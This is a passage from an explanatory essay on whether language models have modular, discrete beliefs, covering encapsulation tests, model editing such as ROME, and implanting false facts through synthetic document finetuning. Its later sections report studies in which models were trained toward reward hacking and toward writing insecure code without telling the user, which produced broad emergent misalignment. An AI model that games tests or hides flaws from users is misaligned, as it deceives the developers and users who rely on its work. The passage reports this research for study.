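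The preference for few pieces may also cause the decomposition to miss duplicates. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so that it learned to do this in both layers. The decomposition then missed many of the pieces involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment. Csordás and colleagues' networks had learned addition twice without training designed to produce duplicates, so duplicates may be common. Someone using the method to find where a model stores a piece of information might therefore find one copy and miss another.

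These results all come from very small models. The 12-layer model has 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. The smallest model in Han and colleagues' study has 24 billion, more than 350 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in full. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that fully decomposing the most advanced models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has an independent list of such a model's true parts to check the result against.

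## Whether specialised parts are sealed off from other information

Damaging one part of a network shows which tasks depend on that part, but not what information it uses. Similarly, unplugging an office printer stops only the printing, whether it receives files from one computer or many.

### A test for encapsulation

On a given input, a part of a network is encapsulated from a piece of information if three things are true:

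1. The model holds the information.
2. The information is relevant to the part's job.
3. Changing the information leaves the part's output unchanged.

The first condition is needed because a part might not use some information simply because the network lacks it, which isn't encapsulation. Without the second, every part would count as encapsulated from almost everything, since most information is irrelevant to its task. For example, neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects don't use information about the capital of France, because it has no bearing on agreement.

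Testing the third condition requires an intervention. Suppose that, in a story, Ben has built a bridge out of dry spaghetti and is about to stand a brick on it. Inferring how Ben will feel requires a conclusion about physics, that the bridge will collapse. Researchers could find the activity in a model that carries this conclusion and replace it with activity from a version of the story in which the bridge is steel. To confirm that the replacement worked, they would check that the model now predicts the bridge will hold. They would then test whether the output of the model's social-reasoning neurons shifts from disappointment towards pride. The layers in between should run normally, because they might pass the conclusion on in another form.

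If the output shifts, the social neurons are not encapsulated from this information. If it stays the same, they may be encapsulated, but researchers would need to try many stories, because the neurons might use the information in only some of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the information a system consults must not count as part of its input, or every system would be encapsulated by definition. In a transformer, everything reaches a layer through the residual stream, so researchers have to specify beforehand what counts as the part's own input. For Ben's story, that might be whatever the text says about people.

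Encapsulation also concerns what information a system can use now, not what shaped it in the past. People from some hunter-gatherer groups in the Kalahari are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, so years of visual experience may affect how long the lines look, even if measuring them with a ruler does not. Similarly, training on every subject can shape the same weights in a network, but this doesn't show that a part of the network can use information from all those subjects when it processes a particular input.

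### Whether a part can ignore what it can read

The architecture of a transformer seems to rule out encapsulation, because every later layer receives the whole residual stream.

But a neuron can receive information without using it. An MLP neuron computes w · h + b, where h is the activity it receives, w is its list of weights and b is its bias. If h changes by d, this total changes by w · d, which is zero whenever d is at right angles to w. For example, the two signals that share two neurons lie along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the first signal stays at 3 while the second rises from 1 to 5, the activations change from about (2.83, 1.41) to (5.66, −1.41). A later neuron whose weights are (1, 1)/√2 still computes 3 before its bias, although both neurons it reads from have changed.

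A neuron whose input weights ignore a signal cannot start using that signal on a later input, because the weights are fixed after training. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, however, so a change in the ignored signal may still affect the neuron slightly. Attention heads are harder to seal off, because the positions they attend to depend on the input.

A probe cannot show whether a part is sealed off from other information, because it shows only that information is present. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) favour a test from the philosophy of science: X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Encapsulation is the claim that no such intervention exists, so finding one refutes it, but failing to find one, however often, only makes it more likely.

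Most of the relevant experiments test a whole model rather than isolating a part in this way. They change the model's training or the text or images it receives, and then examine its answers.

### Beliefs that affect judgments of logic

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. A part that judged validity from an argument's form would not need facts about penguins or roses. But people tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions, which psychologists call a content effect or belief bias.

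Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar tendency in language models. According to *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), the models were significantly more accurate on arguments like these, called syllogisms, when the conclusions were plausible. The effect also appeared in the Wason selection task, in which people choose cards to turn over to check a rule. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that later studies found the effect across various rules of propositional logic.

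It has not been confined to a few systems. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models with four styles of prompt and three settings for randomness, and most showed significant belief bias. A 2026 competition used 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, each system's score was

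accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE is the content effect, or how much believability influences the system's answers. A system that attended only to form would lose nothing.

Content effects count against the idea that these models judge logic in a sealed module. They do not refute it by themselves, because a sealed part might judge the form correctly before a later part mixes in plausibility. Evidence from inside the models makes that arrangement less likely. *FregeLogic* describes earlier research that found a circuit for syllogisms and reported that additional attention heads contaminate it with beliefs. This is consistent with Fodor's view that reasoning belongs to central systems, which are not encapsulated.

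### Expectations that override an image

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Typically, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors and a language model uses them to write an answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a picture contradicts what such a model has learned. They altered familiar images, for instance by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five models to count.

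The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17.05 per cent accuracy, and only 2.12 per cent for animals' legs. In 75.70 per cent of cases they gave the answer the researchers had predicted from general knowledge or the surrounding pattern. Telling the models to rely only on the image hardly helped. People working under time limits scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

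The researchers also altered six optical illusions, including the Müller-Lyer figure, so that the usual answer became wrong. The models were right about only 23.74 per cent of the altered images. Their accuracy on all the images, half of which were originals, was 50.87 per cent, so they must have been right about roughly 78 per cent of the originals. What the models had learned about illusions outweighed what the altered images showed, whereas knowledge does not change how the Müller-Lyer lines look to people.

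Vo and colleagues found that probes on vision encoders could count the legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The five main models are proprietary, so these encoders presumably came from other models. This looks like encapsulation in the opposite direction, because the encoder holds relevant information that isn't reflected in the answer. But when the researchers removed the images' backgrounds, average accuracy rose to 38.14 per cent and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12 per cent. The later stages can therefore use the visual evidence at least some of the time, but expectation usually outweighs it.

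Nobody seems to have traced where this happens. *CounterCount* (2026) notes that existing studies of how these models count internally used ordinary images, in which what the model expects matches what the image shows. The results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Why information might not reach the part that needs it

Language models also fail to use facts that would help them. Such a failure could have at least three causes, which would produce different patterns.

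| Explanation | What goes wrong | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | The model holds the information on this input, but the part that needs it cannot use it | Changing the information affects other parts but not this one, however firmly the model holds it |
| Fragmentation | The information is in a store that the present context does not activate | Groups of facts become available and unavailable together, and a correction in one context does not reach another |
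| Weak learning | Training left only a faint trace, or one that works from a single cue | Answers vary around the right one, or the failure disappears with more training or training of a different kind |

### Facts that a model cannot combine

Someone who learns that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing can work out where Russ's spouse was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models 693 pairs of invented facts like these, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the two-step questions about the other 243 pairs.

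The models recalled the single facts perfectly, so weak recall does not explain why they did no better than chance on the two-step questions when they had to answer immediately. They generally did well when they could write out the intermediate step, so writing down Hay's name was enough to connect the facts.

The order of a transformer's layers might explain this, but there is evidence against it. Suppose the weights that link Russ to Hay are in layer 20 and those that link Hay to Showing are in layer 10. By the time the model identified Hay, it would already have passed the layer it needed to look up Hay's birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so the models should have got about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into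 later ones, and the model still failed to answer the questions.

They suspect that the models learned Hay's name in two forms that do not match, one as an answer to produce and the other as a cue for looking up facts. Other results show that models can sometimes connect the two steps. They did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. Llama 3 8B also had some success when the second fact was real. After learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. Its accuracy was above 99 per cent on the invented facts and about 65 per cent on the real ones, but only about 20 per cent on the two-step questions. If the model combined the facts automatically, we would expect that last figure to be close to 65 per cent.

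The failures with two invented facts do not establish encapsulation, because nobody showed that the models had identified Hay internally when they read the question about Russ's spouse. The researchers had tried training one layer to represent the intermediate name, but this did not carry over to new questions. Biran and colleagues, whom Balesni and colleagues cite, provide better evidence. They found that models often identify the intermediate person or thing in real-world questions, but that later layers do not use it. To show encapsulation, researchers would have to replace Hay with someone else in the model's activity and find that the lookup's result stays the same even when the replacement's birthplace is well known. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

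### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is another case in which a model fails to use what it has learned. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", then gave them the film and asked for the director. With standard next-word training, accuracy was near zero, even though training had shown other facts in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that such a test is fair only if the answer to the reversed question follows from the original fact. For example, if Anna is taller than Ben, it follows that Ben is shorter than Anna, not that he is taller.

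Other forms of training can reduce the problem. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained two small models to restore hidden words, accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose to 86.4 per cent for one and 45.0 per cent for the other. When they never hid the celebrity's name, so that neither model had to predict it, accuracy fell back to zero.

They then looked for signs that the successful models had stored each fact once and could use it in both directions. The models' activity for a fact was very different from their activity for its reverse. In one model, a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference in activity between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the two directions behave like separate entries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they recorded the activity just before the answer,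 when one question called for a film and the other for a person. We would expect the activity to differ even if both answers depended on a single stored fact.

The original failure is probably a limitation of what the models learned. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts and found that the cause was the order of words in training, not a failure to understand inverse relations. Training in both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) notes that training on reversed text helps, whereas paraphrasing the original sentence does not. If the film's title never leads the model to the director, the first condition for encapsulation is not met. There is also little sign of fragmentation, since access seems to depend on the direction of each fact rather than on a context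 that makes many facts available together.

### Facts available in one language

Language is a more natural boundary for a separate store, because it affects a whole conversation. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how well facts cross this boundary. They took a collection of Persian text, removed every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, and trained an English model further on the rest. For each fact, the model then chose the answer from five similar options.

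Of the facts it answered correctly in English, the model trained without the relevant Persian text answered 39.9 per cent correctly in Persian, compared with 59.7 per cent for a model trained on the full Persian text. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made little difference (61.6 per cent). The original English model scored 27.5 per cent without any training in Persian, so only a modest amount of knowledge had transferred from English to Persian.

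How much information crossed from English to Persian depended on how often the English training text mentioned the subject. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, accuracy was close to that of the model with no Persian. For those with 100,000 to 10 million, it was 46 to 51 per cent. Weak learning would produce this gradual improvement, but it is not obvious that a sealed store of English knowledge would. The model had never seen the subjects' names in Persian script, so it may not have recognised whom a question was about. It was also very small by current standards, with 572 million parameters.

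Much larger models still have gaps between languages. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of five, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For one question, based on an article that exists only in Hindi, the models had to say when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, which was 1992. If a model stored that fact where only Hindi questions could reach it, its answers in other languages should be guesses unrelated to 1992. If it were merely less confident in those languages, its answers should be scattered around 1992.

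Piratla and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language and combined the answers. The differences between languages shrank steadily as they included more answers. They estimate that low confidence, rather than inaccessible knowledge, fits about 90 per cent of cases on one test and 95 per cent on another. These figures include questions on which the languages agreed from the start, so low confidence may fit a smaller share of the actual failures. But the gap almost vanished when a model was very confident in the original language. Keeping names in the original language closed 60 to 70 per cent of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models, which suggests that names cause much of it.

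Language gaps also occur without a failure to recall a fact. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that models sometimes give the right answer in English when the question calls for another language. Models do worse in some languages even on the algorithmic tasks in *XLGoBench* (2026), with the largest gaps in Tamil and Telugu. The facts most likely to be in a separate store are those that a model can recall in a local language but not in English, since weak English is unlikely to explain the failure. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) sorts regional facts in a way that identifies these. To show fragmentation, researchers would have to find that such facts become available in groups, and that after one is corrected in the local language, the model still gives a confident wrong answer in English.

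### Theory of mind as a specialised language

Encapsulation may be too strict a requirement for a module that reasons. People seem to use a specialised system for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, yet almost any fact might help someone decide whether a witness is lying. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose that such a system is like a programming language designed for one kind of problem.

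They compare it to SQL, a language for searching databases. SQL has efficient methods for sorting and filtering records, but no information about flats or railway stations. Someone who wants the ten cheapest flats near a station has to supply the listings and a way to calculate distances. People can therefore use SQL to answer questions about any subject, even though it contains no knowledge of that subject.

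Their example for theory of mind is a real programming language called memo, with terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". The software that runs it contains general rules about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. In one demonstration, a language model supplied the other facts. Travis, who lives in San Diego, buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. Does he think she studies at Irvine? The language model listed the campuses, rated each way of getting there and wrote a memo program. The program assumes that a traveller chooses option a with a probability proportional to

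exp(β × U(a)),

where U(a) is the option's rating and β is how reliably people choose the best one. For Irvine, the ratings were 4 for driving, 2 for the train and −2 for flying. For Berkeley, they were 1, 0 and 5. If β is 1, someone going to Irvine would fly about 0.2 per cent of the time and someone going to Berkeley about 98 per cent, so Travis probably does not think his friend is at Irvine.

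Changing the travel ratings would change this conclusion, so memo is not encapsulated from them. Chandra and colleagues say it has Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation, because it can use any small selection of outside information, but only what someone supplies. Its rules also stay the same whatever the subject, so no fact about California can alter how it infers goals from actions.

Fodor could reply that this leaves the hardest part of the problem to the language model. In the demonstration, the model had to select which facts about Travis's journey mattered, and it could draw on everything it had learned. Chandra and colleagues accept this division of labour, and claim only to show that such a system is possible, not that people or language models have one.

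A part of a neural network that worked like memo would process facts about any subject in the same way. Neurons that infer how Ben feels about his bridge should use the conclusion that it will collapse, and the same neurons should matter in a story about a burnt cake or a failed exam. Disrupting them should impair the inference about feelings in every story but leave the conclusions about the bridge, cake and exam intact. It is not clear that current models have such a part, because social reasoning was the domain in which Han and colleagues found no statistically significant selective damage.

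## Whether one belief can be changed without changing others

If Ramsey and colleagues are right about distributed networks, nobody should be able to change one of a language model's beliefs without changing unrelated ones. Researchers who edit models try to make such isolated changes, usually to correct or update a fact, so their results are the most direct test of whether a model's beliefs are functionally discrete.

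Suppose researchers edit a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edit should also change the model's related answers, such as its advice for tourists in Paris, but not unrelated ones.

A rational believer would fail a stricter test that allowed only one belief to change. Someone who thought the Eiffel Tower was in Rome and also a short walk from the Louvre would have to give up one of those beliefs. It isn't always clear which beliefs should go. Someone might have moved the tower, or it might have been in Rome all along and millions of photographs are misleading. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Believe It or Not* for the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which leaves open whether the length of a year changes or something else keeps it the same.

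### Adding a value along a key

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME ("rank-one model editing"), one of the best-known ways to edit a single fact. ROME treats the second weight matrix in an MLP layer as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key is the pattern of activity in the layer's neurons when the model processes a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. The value is what the layer then adds to the residual stream. ROME changes the value that the matrix returns for one key.

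If W is the matrix, k* is the key and v* is the new value, the simplest version of the update is

W_new = W + (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*).

The output for any other key k then changes by

(v* − W k*) × (k* · k) / (k* · k*).

For example, suppose each value is a single number and we want to raise the answer for the key (1, 0) by 3. The update adds (3, 0) to the weights. If a second fact has the key (0.6, 0.8), its answer rises by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The answer for a fact with the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to the first key, does not change.

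ROME's actual formula, which *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) sets out, reduces this interference. It replaces k*ᵀ in the update with (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and divides by (C⁻¹k*) · k* instead of k* · k*. C is a matrix that summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues calculated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. If C were calculated from only the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the update would add (3, −2.25) to the weights. The first answer would still rise by 3, and the second would change by 3 × 0.6 − 2.25 × 0.8 = 0. But the answer for (0, 1), which the simple update did not change, would fall by 2.25. With only two neurons, no update can change the first answer and leave both of the others unchanged.

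Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves more room, but they also have many more facts to protect, which may help explain why damage from edits builds up. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the original ROME could make a model collapse after a series of edits. A corrected version avoided the collapse, but the model still slowly got worse at other tasks as edits accumulated. A clean result from one edit therefore doesn't show that researchers could change a thousand beliefs this way.

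### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 if researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". They then copy the activity of a few layers from the undisturbed run into the noisy one. If this restores the probability of "Seattle", those layers carry information about the fact.

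On average, the early and middle layers had the largest effect, so ROME edits layer 6 of the 28 layers in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts one by one, many seemed to be elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then tested whether an edit works better at a layer where tracing finds the fact. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

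(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

where both probabilities are for the answer the researchers want.

The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the tracing results were almost unrelated to how well edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1 per cent.

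Nearly all the edits worked, so success didn't vary much within a layer, which left little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. Tracing was somewhat more useful when the task was to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, which is very similar to tracing itself. Even then, the choice of layer mattered far more.

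A transformer's layers all add to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may outweigh information from another without erasing it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the old belief was in the edited weights, or that it has gone.

### What follows from an edited fact

An edit to one belief should also change others that depend on it, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Many tests of editing barely measure them. Hase and colleagues, for example, describe scores for whether an edit survives rewording and whether it spills over to similar subjects. If an edit puts Paris in Italy, the model should still place Marseille in France. A model could do well on both scores and still output that Parisians vote in French elections.

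Slocum and colleagues note that earlier work, including a study of ripple effects by Cohen and colleagues, concentrated on direct recall and simple logical implications. Their own tests went further. For one false fact, that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.

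When Slocum and colleagues edited Llama 3.3 70B with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, the model did poorly on tests like these. The edits often succeeded for one aspect or consequence of a fact but did not produce a coherent belief. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it changes one short statement at a time and the researchers had to break descriptions several paragraphs long into separate edits. Still, a state that affects the answer to one question but not to a related one lacks what Stich called inferential promiscuity.

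### Beliefs implanted with documents

Slocum and colleagues had more success with synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false fact for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each fact. They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds, one at a time.

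| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Withstood challenges, and even a strict probe could not tell these facts from true ones |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Withstood challenges, but the strict probe detected two facts out of five |
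| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenges, but the strict probe detected these facts |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way when challenged, and the strict probe detected these facts |

To challenge an implanted fact, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had only read the fact in a prompt used it well in other tasks but often abandoned it under this pressure. Models trained on the documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against them.

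The belief about gravity was less consistent. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the model identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, though one inconsistent belief is not enough to show fragmentation.

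Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, using probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probes generally classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. But the probes gave the same result for facts that a model had only read in a prompt, and those models often stopped asserting them when challenged. The probe results are therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

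For the stricter test in the table, they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the true ones from the false ones. A probe could succeed at this without detecting disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on traces of that difference.

### What happens to the other beliefs

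Slocum and colleagues mixed web pages into the training data and put a special tag before each synthetic document because models otherwise tended to mention the implanted fact in unrelated answers. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had the opposite problem, with models that could recall a fact when asked but often ignored it in tasks where it mattered. For example, a model trained on documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming may not use this when it rewrites a program in TypeScript, unless the documents mention TypeScript. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, so that models would use the facts more. It seems hard to make a model use an implanted belief wherever it is relevant and nowhere else.

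Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training models on documents about a single false fact made them worse at telling real things from invented ones. They measured how strongly the models judged various things to be real, including actual places, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and newly invented names such as the Ondari River. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so someone who used only those tests would have missed this side effect.

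Sutradhar and Roger's own method did less of this damage. They trained one model on documents about many facts, each document preceded by a statement of its fact in a special tag, so that the model would believe any new fact put in the tag. One such fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and in one test they asked the model to plan a trip to the Canadian capital suited to its climate and altitude. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated a new fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts.

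Without the tag, the model was no more likely to assert the false fact than before training, so researchers could add and withdraw a belief without changing the weights again. But the model abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs implanted by training on one fact. It might also have learned only to act as if the facts were true. To check this, Sutradhar and Roger translated the activity in its middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less often than when the original model read the same facts, which suggests that the trained model was not internally rejecting them. They tested models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and expect false beliefs to be harder to implant in more capable ones.

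### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Training can also have effects far beyond its subject. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since reported it in several families of models and after other kinds of narrow training.

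Betley and colleagues' training changed what the model did, but it need not have changed what the model took to be true, just as someone who takes up burglary still knows that it is illegal. So their result doesn't show that a model's states are too entangled for anyone to change one alone. Broad effects also don't show that many states changed. Wang and colleagues, whom Jose and Stastny cite, found features in models' activity that represent a misaligned character and control this behaviour. If training mainly strengthens one such feature, a change to a single state could affect conduct everywhere.

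Jose and Stastny tested how an implanted belief affects a model's behavior after further training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents claiming that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before any test runs. The model defended this view in debate and applied it to related questions. Jose and Stastny then rewarded the model for hacking coding tests. They reasoned that if the model really regarded hacking as harmless, learning to hack should not make it behave badly in other ways.

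Models trained on the documents behaved worse than models that had never seen them. On a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, the four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Telling the model in a training prompt that hacking was acceptable prevented most of the bad behaviour. A further experiment used documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. These did have the intended effect, as models that later learned to hack gave more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

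They call the implanted belief shallow, but a genuine belief might have failed the same test. A belief is supposed to guide inference and action, but it need not control how someone's character changes with practice. A person may sincerely think that bluffing at poker is harmless and still become less honest after years of doing it. The prompt's success weakens this defence, since the same claim did affect what the model learned when it was in the prompt during training. The experiment used one model and one set of coding problems, and the belief was about what is acceptable, so the result may not apply to beliefs about ovens or golfers.

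### Whether the edited beliefs are discrete

These experiments count against the strongest reading of Ramsey and colleagues' claim, that changing one belief in a distributed network must disturb unrelated beliefs to a similar degree. Researchers can make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, and it will apply this belief to ovens and budgets while keeping most of its other abilities. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece of a network's weights by hand with similarly selective results, although they changed a habit with emoticons rather than a belief.

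Blatant falsehoods are harder to implant, but this isn't evidence against discrete beliefs. The inverse cube law conflicts with much more of what the model has learned than a golfer's career decision does. A person would probably resist the law for the same reason, whether or not their beliefs were discrete.

A more serious difficulty is that no single method has passed the whole test. ROME and AlphaEdit make compact changes to the weights, but in Slocum and colleagues' tests AlphaEdit's changes did not carry over well to their implications. Training on synthetic documents produces beliefs with the right consequences, but using thousands of documents can alter weights throughout a network. These results show that training can change mainly one belief in a model, but not that any separate part held the old belief or holds the new one. Such selective changes would usually be possible even in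 Network A, where Ramsey and colleagues could find no separate beliefs.

Editing a belief tests only whether it can change separately from others. Discrete beliefs are also supposed to act separately, as when Clouseau relies on his belief about the train and not on his belief about the hotel.

### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Tests of ripple effects assume that a model has made a mistake if it contradicts itself after an edit. Hofweber and colleagues question this assumption. People's beliefs should be consistent because the world they learn from contains no contradictions, but a model trained only to predict text learns from writers who disagree with one another, and predicting what they write may require contradictory states. They think that norms of coherence, like the concept of belief, apply to a model only after training that rewards truthful answers or something similar.

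Millière and Buckner give a reason to doubt that the difference is so sharp. They warn against treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. If a model trained only on text revises its states to remove contradictions, we can't determine from its training objective alone whether we should judge those states by their coherence.

Coherence also applies to degrees of belief, or credences. Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's credence in p by asking it whether p is the case:

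credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where each term covers every way of giving that answer. If a model gives 0.6 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and the rest to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The measure assumes that the model answers sincerely, so it would not work for one that can lie.

A believer who aims at truth should have credences in p and not-p that add up to 1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each. We can measure its inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for true and 0 for false) and adding the results. One of the two claims is true and the other false, so the total is

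(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52.

With a credence of 0.5 in each, it would be 0.50. The model would therefore be more accurate with the coherent credences, whichever claim is true.

Hofweber and colleagues think an edit is not a rational change of mind, because something outside the model imposes it and the model is not responding to evidence. They doubt that current language models have evidence. That seems too strong for a model in conversation, since people can get evidence from what others tell them, and users can tell a model things in a prompt. Hofweber and colleagues still hold that norms of coherence apply to the beliefs a model has after an edit, however it came to have them.

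It is harder to tell whether a model is responding to those norms, because a contradiction might be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of inconsistent training text. Some of the same researchers therefore trained a model on partly artificial text whose consistency they could control. The model's probabilities reflected how inconsistent the text was, but when they edited the model, its beliefs changed very differently from an ideal reasoner's.

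A person who notices a contradiction usually tries to resolve it, as Lewis did. Researchers could test whether a model does this by showing it an edited belief and an older, conflicting one, then checking whether it gives one up and stops relying on it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues saw something like the first step in a Qwen model they had trained to believe the false baking temperature. While reasoning, the model acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice, compared the two temperatures and settled on 450°F.

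## Whether many parts of a model read one shared store of beliefs

When researchers train a language model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, the belief can affect both the code it writes for an oven and the budget it draws up for a bakery. The model might hold a separate copy of the belief for each kind of task, or the parts that carry out the tasks might all read the same state. Fodor's account of central systems favours the second arrangement, because a belief has to be available to reasoning about any subject. To check whether a model works this way, researchers have to find a state that represents something as true and then show that many parts of the model use it.

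### Four standards for a representation of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for something like an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what a language model writes. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work well on it. For example, an economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they think, but nobody can pay a language model, and it may have no interest in money.

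They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: the tags are mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
2. Coherence: the tags fit together. If "Paris is in France" has the tag for true, "Paris is not in France" should have the tag for false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the tags works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
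4. Use: the model relies on the tags to work out what to write.

Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well on the first standard and badly on the second. They could distinguish true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly", but none of these statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes may have detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original statements, such as whether the words usually occur together.

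Burns and colleagues instead trained probes mainly to give coherent answers, so they did not need to know which statements were true. But a probe could give coherent answers without tracking truth. For example, it could track what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, which is about as consistent as what is true in the real world. The probes were also unreliable when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negations.

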